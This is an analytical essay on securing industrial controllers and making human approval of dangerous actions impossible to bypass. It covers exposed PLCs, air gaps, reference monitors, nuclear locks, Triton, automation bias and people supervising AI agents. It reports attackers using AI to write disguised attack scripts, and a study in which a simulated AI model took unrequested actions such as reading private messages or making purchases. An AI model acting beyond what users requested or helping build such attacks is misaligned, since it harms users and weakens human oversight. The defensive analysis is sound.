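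*Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (Food Manufacturing, 2026) reported that CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. The count includes every system in which CISA observed malicious activity, whether or not it was damaged. The PLC was commonly connected directly to a mobile modem. CISA also warned that operators, suppliers and contractors install undocumented modems that routine security scans miss, so even a well-run organisation may not know it is exposed. The risk is greater when a contractor uses the same setup for many customers, because an attacker who works out how to get into one can try the others.

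Exposed controllers are easy to count because they answer anyone who contacts them. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) gives figures from a scan of the internet on 30 July 2026:

| Maker | Exposed devices | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Automation | 4,148 | 71% in the United States, 11.5% in Canada |
| Siemens (S7-1200 model only) | 4,117 | 86% in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria |
| Schneider Electric (all equipment, not only PLCs) | 2,072 | 55.5% in Turkey and Australia |

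Three American mobile carriers connected 59 per cent of the Rockwell devices, which fits CISA's warning about modems. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) reported 5,219 such devices in April, 3,891 of them in the United States. The American figure fell by about a quarter in under four months. Official warnings may have persuaded owners to disconnect their devices, but such counts also vary as devices go on and offline. The figures do not show how many of the devices control anything dangerous.

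In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on Siemens controllers. The attackers use internet scanning services such as Censys to find exposed controllers. They then have AI write attack scripts from public information about known flaws, and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The targeted models include controllers built for safety functions. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably exploring sites and refining their tools to cause damage later, but report no disruption from this activity so far.

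The agencies add that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible because most programmers are unfamiliar with industrial equipment, which used to give it some protection. The weaknesses are old, such as default passwords, outdated software and a public address, but AI makes them more dangerous by enabling more people to exploit them. AI is much less help to an attacker who has no route to the controller.

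Disconnecting the equipment is the main remedy in all these warnings. The FBI and EPA also tell owners to leave a controller's key switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program. Owners should check the program first, because the switch would also protect a program that an attacker has already altered.

### The argument that air gaps are a myth

Some specialists conclude from this sort of evidence that owners should stop relying on air gaps altogether. Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security practitioner, made the best-known case for this in the early 2010s. It runs roughly as follows:

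1. A modern control system needs a steady supply of information from outside, including software patches, antivirus updates, corrected control programs from consultants and new production recipes.
2. If the owner cuts the network connection, staff bring these things in by USB stick, laptop, disc or modem.
3. Such routes are harder to manage than a network connection, and malware can use them just as easily.
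4. Inspectors do not find air gaps when they look for them. Sean McGurk, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity operations centre, said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies his colleagues had never found a control network separated from the office network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250.
5. The big equipment makers have stopped recommending air gaps. Siemens removed the advice from its security notices, and one of its directors declared the completely isolated control system a thing of the past.
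6. An owner who believes that a system is isolated will neglect its other defences.

Byres concluded that true air gaps do not exist in industrial control systems and that companies should design their security without them. He allowed for exceptions at the extremes, such as a household thermostat and, from what he had heard, the controls of nuclear reactors.

By a "true" air gap, Byres meant complete isolation from the outside world, so for him a USB stick was enough to disprove the gap. On the ordinary definition, a network that receives its updates by USB stick still has an air gap. On that definition, the need for outside information shows that an air gap leaves a route open, as Stuxnet confirmed, but not that air gaps don't exist.

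McGurk's figures are the strongest evidence in the argument because they concern network connections. They come from American companies more than a decade ago, and perhaps not typical ones, but Davis-Besse and the Polish plant suggest that the pattern is real. The figures show that owners rarely have the gap they claim, which is good reason to doubt other owners' assurances but no reason to think that air gaps don't work. The makers' silence is weaker evidence, because they sell connected products and because allied governments have since moved the other way, asking operators through CI Fortify to be ready to disconnect.

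Byres's weakest claim was that media carried in by hand are just as easy to infect as a network. The cases suggest that attacking through such media takes much more effort. To damage the centrifuges at Natanz, the attackers needed inside knowledge of the plant, a program that could work unattended and a person to carry it in. The attackers who shut water utilities out of their own controllers in July 2026 only had to find a device on the internet and get into it. ESET knew of 17 malware families for air-gapped networks from a decade and a half, most of them made by state-backed groups, while CISA counted over 100 exposed water systems under attack in one month. The first figure counts tools and the second counts targets, and spies are better at staying hidden than vandals. Even so, a great many attacks like Stuxnet would have to have gone undiscovered to make up the difference.

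An air gap can help even against attackers with state connections, because an attacker with many possible targets and limited time has reason to leave the harder ones alone. The Iranian-affiliated group had such connections, and it went after whatever controllers it could reach over the internet. A defender of Byres might reply that states are the attackers a power grid or a missile battery has to worry about, and that a state will make the effort to cross the gap. Some states will. When a state wants one target above all others, the gap delays the attack and forces the attacker to take risks, but the owner should plan on its eventually failing.

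Byres's warning about complacency holds up best. The Polish plant's controller had its factory password, probably because someone assumed that no stranger could reach it. Owners of air-gapped systems can avoid that assumption by testing regularly for forgotten connections and protecting the equipment inside as though someone may get in. CERT Polska recommends the same for private mobile networks and wants owners to include them in security tests.

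### Patching faster across a gap

Byres began with the need for patches, which has grown since then because AI now finds software flaws faster than people did. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 on a string of technology outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and others. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hasty fixes can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

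Those were mostly office systems. On a control network, a faulty patch can stop a turbine or a pump. In their advisory on Siemens controllers, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA therefore tell owners to try every update on a test system before using it in production, but also to install critical patches as soon as possible, starting with controllers that face the internet. Attackers can now turn a published flaw into a working script very quickly, so the owner of an exposed controller has to choose between the risk of a faulty patch and the risk of an attack during testing.

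An air gap eases that choice because it gives the owner time to test a patch properly and install it at the next outage. But more patches mean more USB sticks and laptops crossing the gap, which is the one route attackers have repeatedly used. It probably makes sense to collect patches and bring them in together on media that staff have checked, and to hurry only for flaws that malware on a USB stick could exploit.

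Putting off patches because a network is air-gapped works only while the gap exists. If a forgotten link connects the network to another one, it is exposed with months of patches missing, and its owner is in no hurry to install them. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited six months before the worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but the plant's engineers had not installed it.

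## What would make a human approval rule impossible to bypass

An intruder who crosses an air gap can still fail if the equipment does nothing dangerous without a person's approval. Much depends on how the owner enforces that rule. At the hypothetical substation, the key switch stopped an intruder because the owner had wired it into the circuit that carries remote commands. A staff handbook rule requiring a supervisor's consent would have stopped only people who followed it.

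An approval step cannot be bypassed if every route to the action passes through it and the controlled system cannot alter it. Computer scientists worked out these requirements half a century ago for a different problem.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user who was authorized to use the system. Guards and locked doors would not stop such a user from writing a program that altered the operating system and switched off its security checks.

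The panel recommended a "reference monitor", a check between programs and everything they might use. When a program tries to read a file, change one or start another program, the monitor consults a table. The rows list users and programs, the columns list the things they might want to use, and each cell holds the permitted actions, such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

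1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement matters because ordinary testing proves little. The Air Force already used "tiger teams", experts who tried to break into its computers, and every known attempt had succeeded. But the panel pointed out that a failed attempt would not have shown a system to be secure, since a better team might have got in. An examiner can check every case only if the mechanism is small.

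A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have solved the problem, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

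Anderson required any program exempt from the check to be treated as part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave two related principles the names engineers still use. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. "Fail-safe defaults" means denying access by default and granting it only to those with permission.

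The reference monitor depends on the computer correctly identifying each user, on someone protecting the building and the communication lines, and on the hardware working. A thief who logs in with a stolen password will therefore pass the check.

### Four conditions for human approval

The same scheme can describe a weapon or a power grid. The request becomes a command to fire a missile or open a breaker, and a person, instead of a table, decides whether to allow it. The three requirements still apply, but relying on a person adds a fourth.

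**Every route to the action must pass through the approval step.** An owner can check this only by listing the routes. At the substation, a command to the breaker can come from the control server, an engineer's laptop connected to the remote terminal unit, the handle on the breaker, or the protective relay. The key switch blocks only commands from the control server. The owner exempted the relay on purpose, so by Anderson's rule it is part of the approval mechanism, and the owner has to guard its settings as carefully as the key.

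**The controlled system cannot alter the approval step.** If the same server sends commands and runs the screen where a supervisor approves them, anyone who takes over that server can also forge the approvals. The same problem arises if the system can install its own updates or create accounts for approvers.

**The approval step would need to be small enough to verify.** An electrician can test a key switch in a few minutes, but nobody can completely test a software approval process, because it depends on an operating system, a network and a database of users.

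**The person actually decides.** An employee who approves every request without considering it can still satisfy the first three conditions. To decide, a person must understand the request, have some information that the requesting system did not supply, have time to use it, and be free to refuse. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) similarly defines meaningful control as requiring both an understanding of how a system decides and an effective way to intervene.

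An inspector can check the first three conditions before the equipment goes into service. The fourth depends on who is on duty, how tired they are and how many requests they have already approved that day, so judging it requires evidence about human behaviour.

### Approval and veto

Many systems that people describe as having human approval only offer a veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a "gate" and a veto a "switch". They point out that the two are adjacent levels on a widely used scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. This single step reverses the effect of silence, so if the person has fainted, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

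A mandatory signature counts as approval, even if signing is routine, because the action cannot proceed without it. A person who watches closely and chooses not to object has only declined to use a veto. Software can blur this distinction with a timer. If a request goes through after 30 seconds without an answer, the person has only a veto, even if the button on the screen is labeled "Approve".

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto matters most when an attacker or a fault cuts the person off. Suppose a missile battery loses the link to its commander. If firing needs approval, the battery does not fire, so an enemy who jams the link can disable the defence but cannot make it fire. If the commander has only a veto, the battery keeps firing at whatever it selects, with no human check. A designer can find out which arrangement a system really has by unplugging the operator's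 console during a test.

A rule that blocks action by default can still have serious consequences when communication fails. In October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, former launch officer John Noonan blamed one faulty circuit board and called the episode "a very serious reliability issue". None of the missiles launched, so the prohibition held, but the worry was that the crews might have been unable to carry out a genuine order.

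Some actions happen too fast for a person to approve or veto. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can intervene during the braking, but someone can set the system's sensitivity in advance. They count this as human involvement, rather than just design, only if the person can look at how the system behaves and revise the limits. When people control a machine through preset limits, those limits need the same protection as an approval button, because anyone who can change them can permit actions that no person has approved.

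An owner can set different approval rules for different actions. In many plants, it makes sense to require approval to start a dangerous process but let any person or sensor stop it. This works if stopping is safe, but a grid operator can't rely on it because cutting the power to prevent one accident may cause another at a hospital.

### Who can remove the rule

An owner can enforce an approval rule in several ways, which differ mainly in who can override the rule and from where. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

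| Means | How it works | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Staff have orders not to act without approval. | Managers can rewrite it, and anyone at the controls can ignore it. |
| Contract | A supplier or customer promises to keep a person's approval in the process. | The parties can amend it. Either can also break it and face the consequences later. |
| Software check | The program rejects a command that lacks an approval. | Administrators, the supplier through an update, or an intruder with the same access. |
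| Separate hardware | A different device blocks the command until it receives the approval. | Someone who can reach and rewire it, or reprogram it if it is programmable. |
| Physical key | A switch breaks the circuit until someone turns it on site. | Whoever holds the key, or someone on site with tools. |

This order is a judgement about ordinary cases. A contract is stronger than a policy mainly because an outside party has a reason to object when someone breaks it. For example, a software company's contract might forbid a military customer to use its product to fire weapons without human approval. An air gap, though itself a safeguard, can weaken this contract, because the company can't object to a breach it doesn't know about, and it may never learn of one if the customer runs the software on an air-gapped classified network.

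A software check can stop an unapproved command when someone sends it, but it can be bypassed by people who may never visit the site, such as the supplier's programmers or anyone who steals an administrator's password. Putting the check on separate hardware keeps most of them from bypassing it, provided nobody can reprogram that hardware over the network. A key-operated switch in the control circuit stops the rest, but it doesn't protect against the employee who holds the key.

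Strong safeguards, such as a key switch, still depend on weaker ones, such as written policy, because someone has to set the rules for who keeps the key, who may turn it and when to take it out.

### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons have some of the strictest approval mechanisms. The best known is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside a weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code.

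The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) out of concern that its allies could use American nuclear weapons without authority. Around 1960, these weapons were on alert in NATO countries aboard aircraft with foreign pilots. American inspectors at one German airfield found that the only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked how he would stop a pilot who took off without authority, he said he would shoot the pilot, and the physicist Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

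Records collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials wanted the locks in case an ally seized a weapon or a deranged person tried to fire one. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans to install the locks were under way. The American military resisted at first, but accepted the locks partly because they allowed it to keep control of the weapons while spreading them over more bases, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy.

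The designers recognised early that a thief would try to go around the lock instead of guessing the code, so they placed the lock deep inside the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. Later versions also disable the weapon permanently if someone enters too many wrong codes or tampers with it, and it must then go back to the factory.

PALs do well on the first three conditions because arming depends on the lock, tampering ruins the weapon, and the mechanism has one narrow job. Outsiders have to take the third partly on trust, since the details are secret. For most of the Cold War, the weakness was incomplete coverage. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no PAL, and fitting them took two more years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe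 still relied on mechanical combination locks.

A PAL cannot meet the fourth condition by itself, because it checks whether someone has entered the right unlocking code but cannot check whether the president gave the order. The president carries different codes, which prove the president's identity to the people who receive the order. Many more people have access to the unlocking codes, so control over the weapon also depends on how those people store and release them.

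### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

In 2004 Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer for American Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, wrote that the code for unlocking the missiles had been eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. When the story resurfaced in 2013, a congressional committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the military's reply that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

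Blair (2015) cited documents in response. The launch crews had a panel with eight small wheels for entering a code. According to the June 1973 technical manual, the wheels stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions." To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the wheels. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code first, and an unlock code first appears in the March 1978 checklist.

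The manual's wording is compatible with the military's account, because the normal setting may not be the one used for a launch. But the missing step in the checklist makes that reading hard to defend, and Blair also remembered the procedure from his own service.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs, raised a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), pointing out that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems". A PAL locks the warhead, while a use control system stops the missile from launching or the aircraft from releasing it. The panel in the story belonged to a use control system. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials had put off deciding whether to fit PALs to Minuteman missiles. The zeros are therefore not evidence about the codes of PALs in Europe.

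The location of the code matters more than its digits. Blair quotes the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. To make this safe, it decided to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the centre and giving it to the crew only as part of a launch order. So before the change, a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. A random eight-digit code kept in the same room would have failed as an approval step too, because nobody outside the room had to approve anything.

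For about 15 years, the system's panel worked as a switch, although it looked like a lock. The military's own history thus supports the main part of Blair's claim, regardless of which digits were set on the wheels.

### Two people and two keys

Until 1977 the main barrier to an unauthorised launch was the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. The equipment required two people to turn the keys, but the rule was also partly a written policy, and Blair recalls that crews had been sleeping on duty "all along" while the Air Force ignored it. Half of the rule's purpose was for each person to watch what the other did to the equipment, which a sleeping crew member could not do.

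*The myth of the big red button*, by the Air Force writer Jason Wiese, describes the present launch procedure. The crew first unlocks the missile with a code from outside. Its two members must then turn a key and three other switches at the same moment. That sends one "launch vote" to the missile, which needs votes from two crews in separate launch centres. At least four people must therefore cooperate, and the two crews are kilometres apart, so neither can threaten or persuade the other face to face.

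The arrangement also guards against crews who refuse to launch. If the crew of one launch centre tries to block an authorised launch, several other centres can override it, and if all the centres are out of action, an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio. The Air Force screens its crews for people who might launch without an order and for people who might not turn their keys when they receive one.

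The crews check whether an order is genuine, not whether the weapons should be used. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2025, describes the same division in all known nuclear forces, in which the national leader or leaders decide, and a human chain passes on the order and blocks any launch that has not been ordered. In the United States, the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. The two-person rule makes it very hard for anyone else to start a nuclear war, but the fourth condition depends on one person's judgement.

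### The shutdown button in a reactor

The manual shutdown of a nuclear reactor shows how strong a simple mechanism can be. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When a breaker cuts the current to the magnets, gravity pulls the rods in and the chain reaction stops. The operators' switch in the control room has its own wires to the breakers, so their command does not pass through the plant's control software. A power failure has the same effect as pressing the switch.

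In February 1983, the automatic system at the Salem plant in New Jersey detected a problem and signalled the breakers to open, but both stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The manual switch worked because it acted on the breakers through a second mechanism that the automatic signal did not use. If both commands had relied on the same mechanism, the manual switch would probably have failed too.

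This switch lets a person stop a running reactor, and it is effective because the reactor has one safe state that needs no power and no further decisions. An approval rule for a weapon can use the same idea if a broken wire prevents the weapon from firing. The idea is much harder to apply to a power grid, where no single arrangement of the breakers is safe at all times.

### Triton and the key in the wrong position

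In 2017 attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, could have kept the system from shutting the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

The controller had a physical key that was supposed to block changes to the safety program in the "run" position and allowed them in the "program" position. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the key was in the program position while the plant was operating. Setting it to run would have made the manipulation much less likely.

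Luck saved the plant. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. Even then, the staff did not suspect an attack. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) reports that the plant's technical support could not explain the fault at first, and that the owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

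The owner lost one of the strongest means of enforcement without anyone breaking the lock. A key does not protect the controller while it is in the program position, and someone looking at a screen may not know the key's position. Jeffries and colleagues therefore recommend using the program position only during real changes and installing an alarm that shows when the controller is in it. The FBI adds that owners should have a procedure for every change of position and regularly check who has the keys.

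Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quoted an official finding that the malware, once in place, worked whatever position the key was in, which suggests that the controller's own software enforced the key's position. A key that physically breaks a circuit does not have that weakness, so an owner should find out which kind of key a device has before relying on it. For the worst case, Jeffries and colleagues suggest pressure relief valves and other protective layers that no program can change, along with safety circuits built from relays, which are harder to attack. They also want staff to be ready to shut the plant down by hand.

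### Why locks have overrides

An approval rule with no exceptions will eventually block a necessary action, perhaps because the only person with the key is ill or a fire has destroyed the approval console. Designers therefore provide overrides, deliberate ways to set a safeguard aside. Warships, for instance, have "battle short" switches that keep equipment running in combat when its protective devices would otherwise turn it off. A captain may rather risk burning out a pump than have it shut down during an attack.

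The political scientist Peter Feaver named the nuclear version the "always/never" problem. War on the Rocks describes it as the requirement that weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. A stronger lock helps prevent unauthorised launches but usually makes authorised ones less reliable. Specialists call preventing unauthorised use "negative control" and ensuring that authorised use succeeds "positive control".

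States differ in how tightly they control their nuclear weapons. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, the political scientist Vipin Narang observed that some cannot risk their forces failing in the worst crises. These states may hold their weapons tightly in peacetime and loosen control as a crisis develops, so a lock that normally works may be open when the danger is greatest.

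American practice has included similar compromises. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. American missile submarines carried no permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks used on other nuclear weapons, at sea, because a submarine may be out of radio contact and strangers are unlikely to get aboard. Launch instead required several keys and much of the crew, and the Navy later added a coded control. On B-1 bombers on alert, ground staff unlocked the PALs before take-off, but the crew still needed another code to release the weapons. The bomber arrangement seems the better compromise because one lock stays closed after the other is opened early.

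The lack of a reliable way to stop an action can be just as serious. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual that told crews what to do if a fault brought a missile about halfway to launching by itself. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He says security teams parked trucks on silos several times during the Cold War.

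Anderson's rule about exemptions also applies to overrides. Whoever can use the override can take the action without approval, so the override is part of the approval mechanism and must meet the same conditions. In particular, the controlled system must have no way to trigger it. A sensible override requires a second person, sets off an alarm that others can see, and expires after a fixed time. With that alarm and time limit, the key in Saudi Arabia would not have stayed in the program position unnoticed.

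### How many approvers?

Simple arithmetic shows how far adding approvers can make a rule safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each approver has a 0.01 probability of wrongly agreeing to a bad request and a 0.05 probability of being unavailable when a good request arrives. At first, assume that the approvers fail independently, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely.

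With one approver, 1% of bad requests get through and 5% of good requests find nobody to approve them.

If two people must both agree, a bad request gets through only when both are wrong:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

But a good request now fails if either person is missing:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

The second approver has made wrong approvals a hundred times rarer but has nearly doubled the number of good requests that get stuck, which is a small-scale example of the always/never problem.

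A third approver can relieve it if any two of the three are enough. A bad request gets through if exactly two are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

A good request gets stuck only if at least two are missing:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

Requiring approval from two of three people lets through fewer bad requests and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single approver. Compared with requiring approval from both of two people, it lets through about three times as many bad requests but blocks far fewer good ones. This helps explain why engineers like voting arrangements for both people and sensors.

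The earlier figure assumes that the approvers err independently. If a false display instead misleads all of them at once in 0.5% of cases, and they all approve the bad request, the chance of a wrong approval becomes 0.005 plus 0.995 times the earlier figure.

| Arrangement | Good request blocked | Bad request approved, independent errors | Bad request approved, with the shared false display |
|---|---|---|---|
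| One approver | 5% | 1% | 1.50% |
| Two of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Three of three | 14.26% | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

The second approver now cuts wrong approvals only to about a third, rather than to a hundredth as before, and further approvers help very little. Even requiring a hundred people to agree could not bring the rate of wrong approvals below 0.5%, because they would all be looking at the same false picture. They would also almost never all be available.

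Shared false displays do occur. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American nuclear warning computer that was in live use, and the screens showed an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so only someone who looks beyond those data can recognise the alarm as false. An attacker can also create a false display, as the Iranian-affiliated group did in 2026 when it altered the figures on operators' screens.

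Giving approvers separate sources of information helps more here than adding approvers. Suppose two approvers must both agree, and each uses a different display that is false in 0.5% of cases, independently of the other. Each approver is then wrong with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 0.015. The chance that both are wrong is 0.015 squared, or about 0.02%, compared with 0.51% when they share a display. At the substation, the employee on site could read a gauge with its own current sensor before turning the key.

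## Whether the person in the loop makes a real decision

Officials often defend automated weapons by arguing that a person is in control because a person must approve each strike. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Cooper added that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot".

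A well-placed lock can guarantee that somebody approves, but the argument also depends on the assumption that this person has the time, independent information, ability and freedom to decide.

The substation employee's approval can become a formality even when the log shows that a person approved every command. This can happen if the employee must answer each request to open a breaker within five seconds, sees only what the control server displays, has never learned to tell a real overload from a faulty reading, or has a manager who treats each refusal as a delay to explain.

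*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats call the stronger requirement "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of research and advocacy on what happens when such control disappears from decisions about force.

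"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the morally important facts of its environment. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. An approval button does not guarantee either condition, because a person can press it without understanding the system or the situation.

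In a letter published in June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation put the standard in more practical terms, asking Congress to ensure that a human operator approves each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Deciding how much time and information is enough is difficult and requires evidence about how people behave.

### Experiments on advice from machines

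Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation.

The classic experiment on automation bias is in Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students using a simple flight simulator had to watch several gauges while doing other tasks. Some had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges,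 the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

These students had independent information in front of them and often didn't use it. The result is old and comes from students in no real danger, but it shows that giving approvers a second source is not enough if they stop looking at it. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that crews of two did no better than people working alone.

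*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

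Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, saying that people who know a little about AI trust it before they learn its limits. The measure is rough, though, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is the right thing to do.

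In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

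| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for age, sex, AI background and other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They also gave more weight to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the public group. This is encouraging for militaries, but cadets' answers to a 12-minute survey may not show how officers would act in a war.

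The second row concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more prone to this than to automation bias. The figures probably overstate the aversion, because those for the public seem to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the person's first answer, and someone who keeps a correct answer the AI has confirmed has not rejected its advice. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of rounds. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 used to calculate the public's percentages.

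Algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of automated systems, can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's computer had correctly identified it as civilian. Training approvers simply to distrust machines would therefore replace errors caused by too much trust with errors caused by too little.

The experiments had conflicting results on what protects people. Horowitz and Kahn found that knowledge of AI mattered, but in the later comparison of West Point cadets with the public, it made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for whether a participant was a cadet. Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, or West Point may select people who are better at such tasks. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public.

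The studies also differ in how often people followed bad advice, from 8% among the cadets to 65% in the flight simulator. One likely reason is that the aircraft experiments made everyone answer before seeing the advice, unlike most approval screens, which show the machine's recommendation first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system more often when they see its decision before forming their own.

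Even a careful approver can make the combined result worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. This suggests that approvers add most when they know something the machine does not, and that they may otherwise overrule it in the wrong cases. The comparison doesn't show that people do worse with AI than without it.

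### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or changing code. Many show the user a permission prompt before they act, so millions of people now do a small version of the approver's job.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on, including all seven unrequested ones. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

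| Who decided | People | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18 | 40.3% |
| An AI reviewer first, then the person | 44 | 10 | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% |

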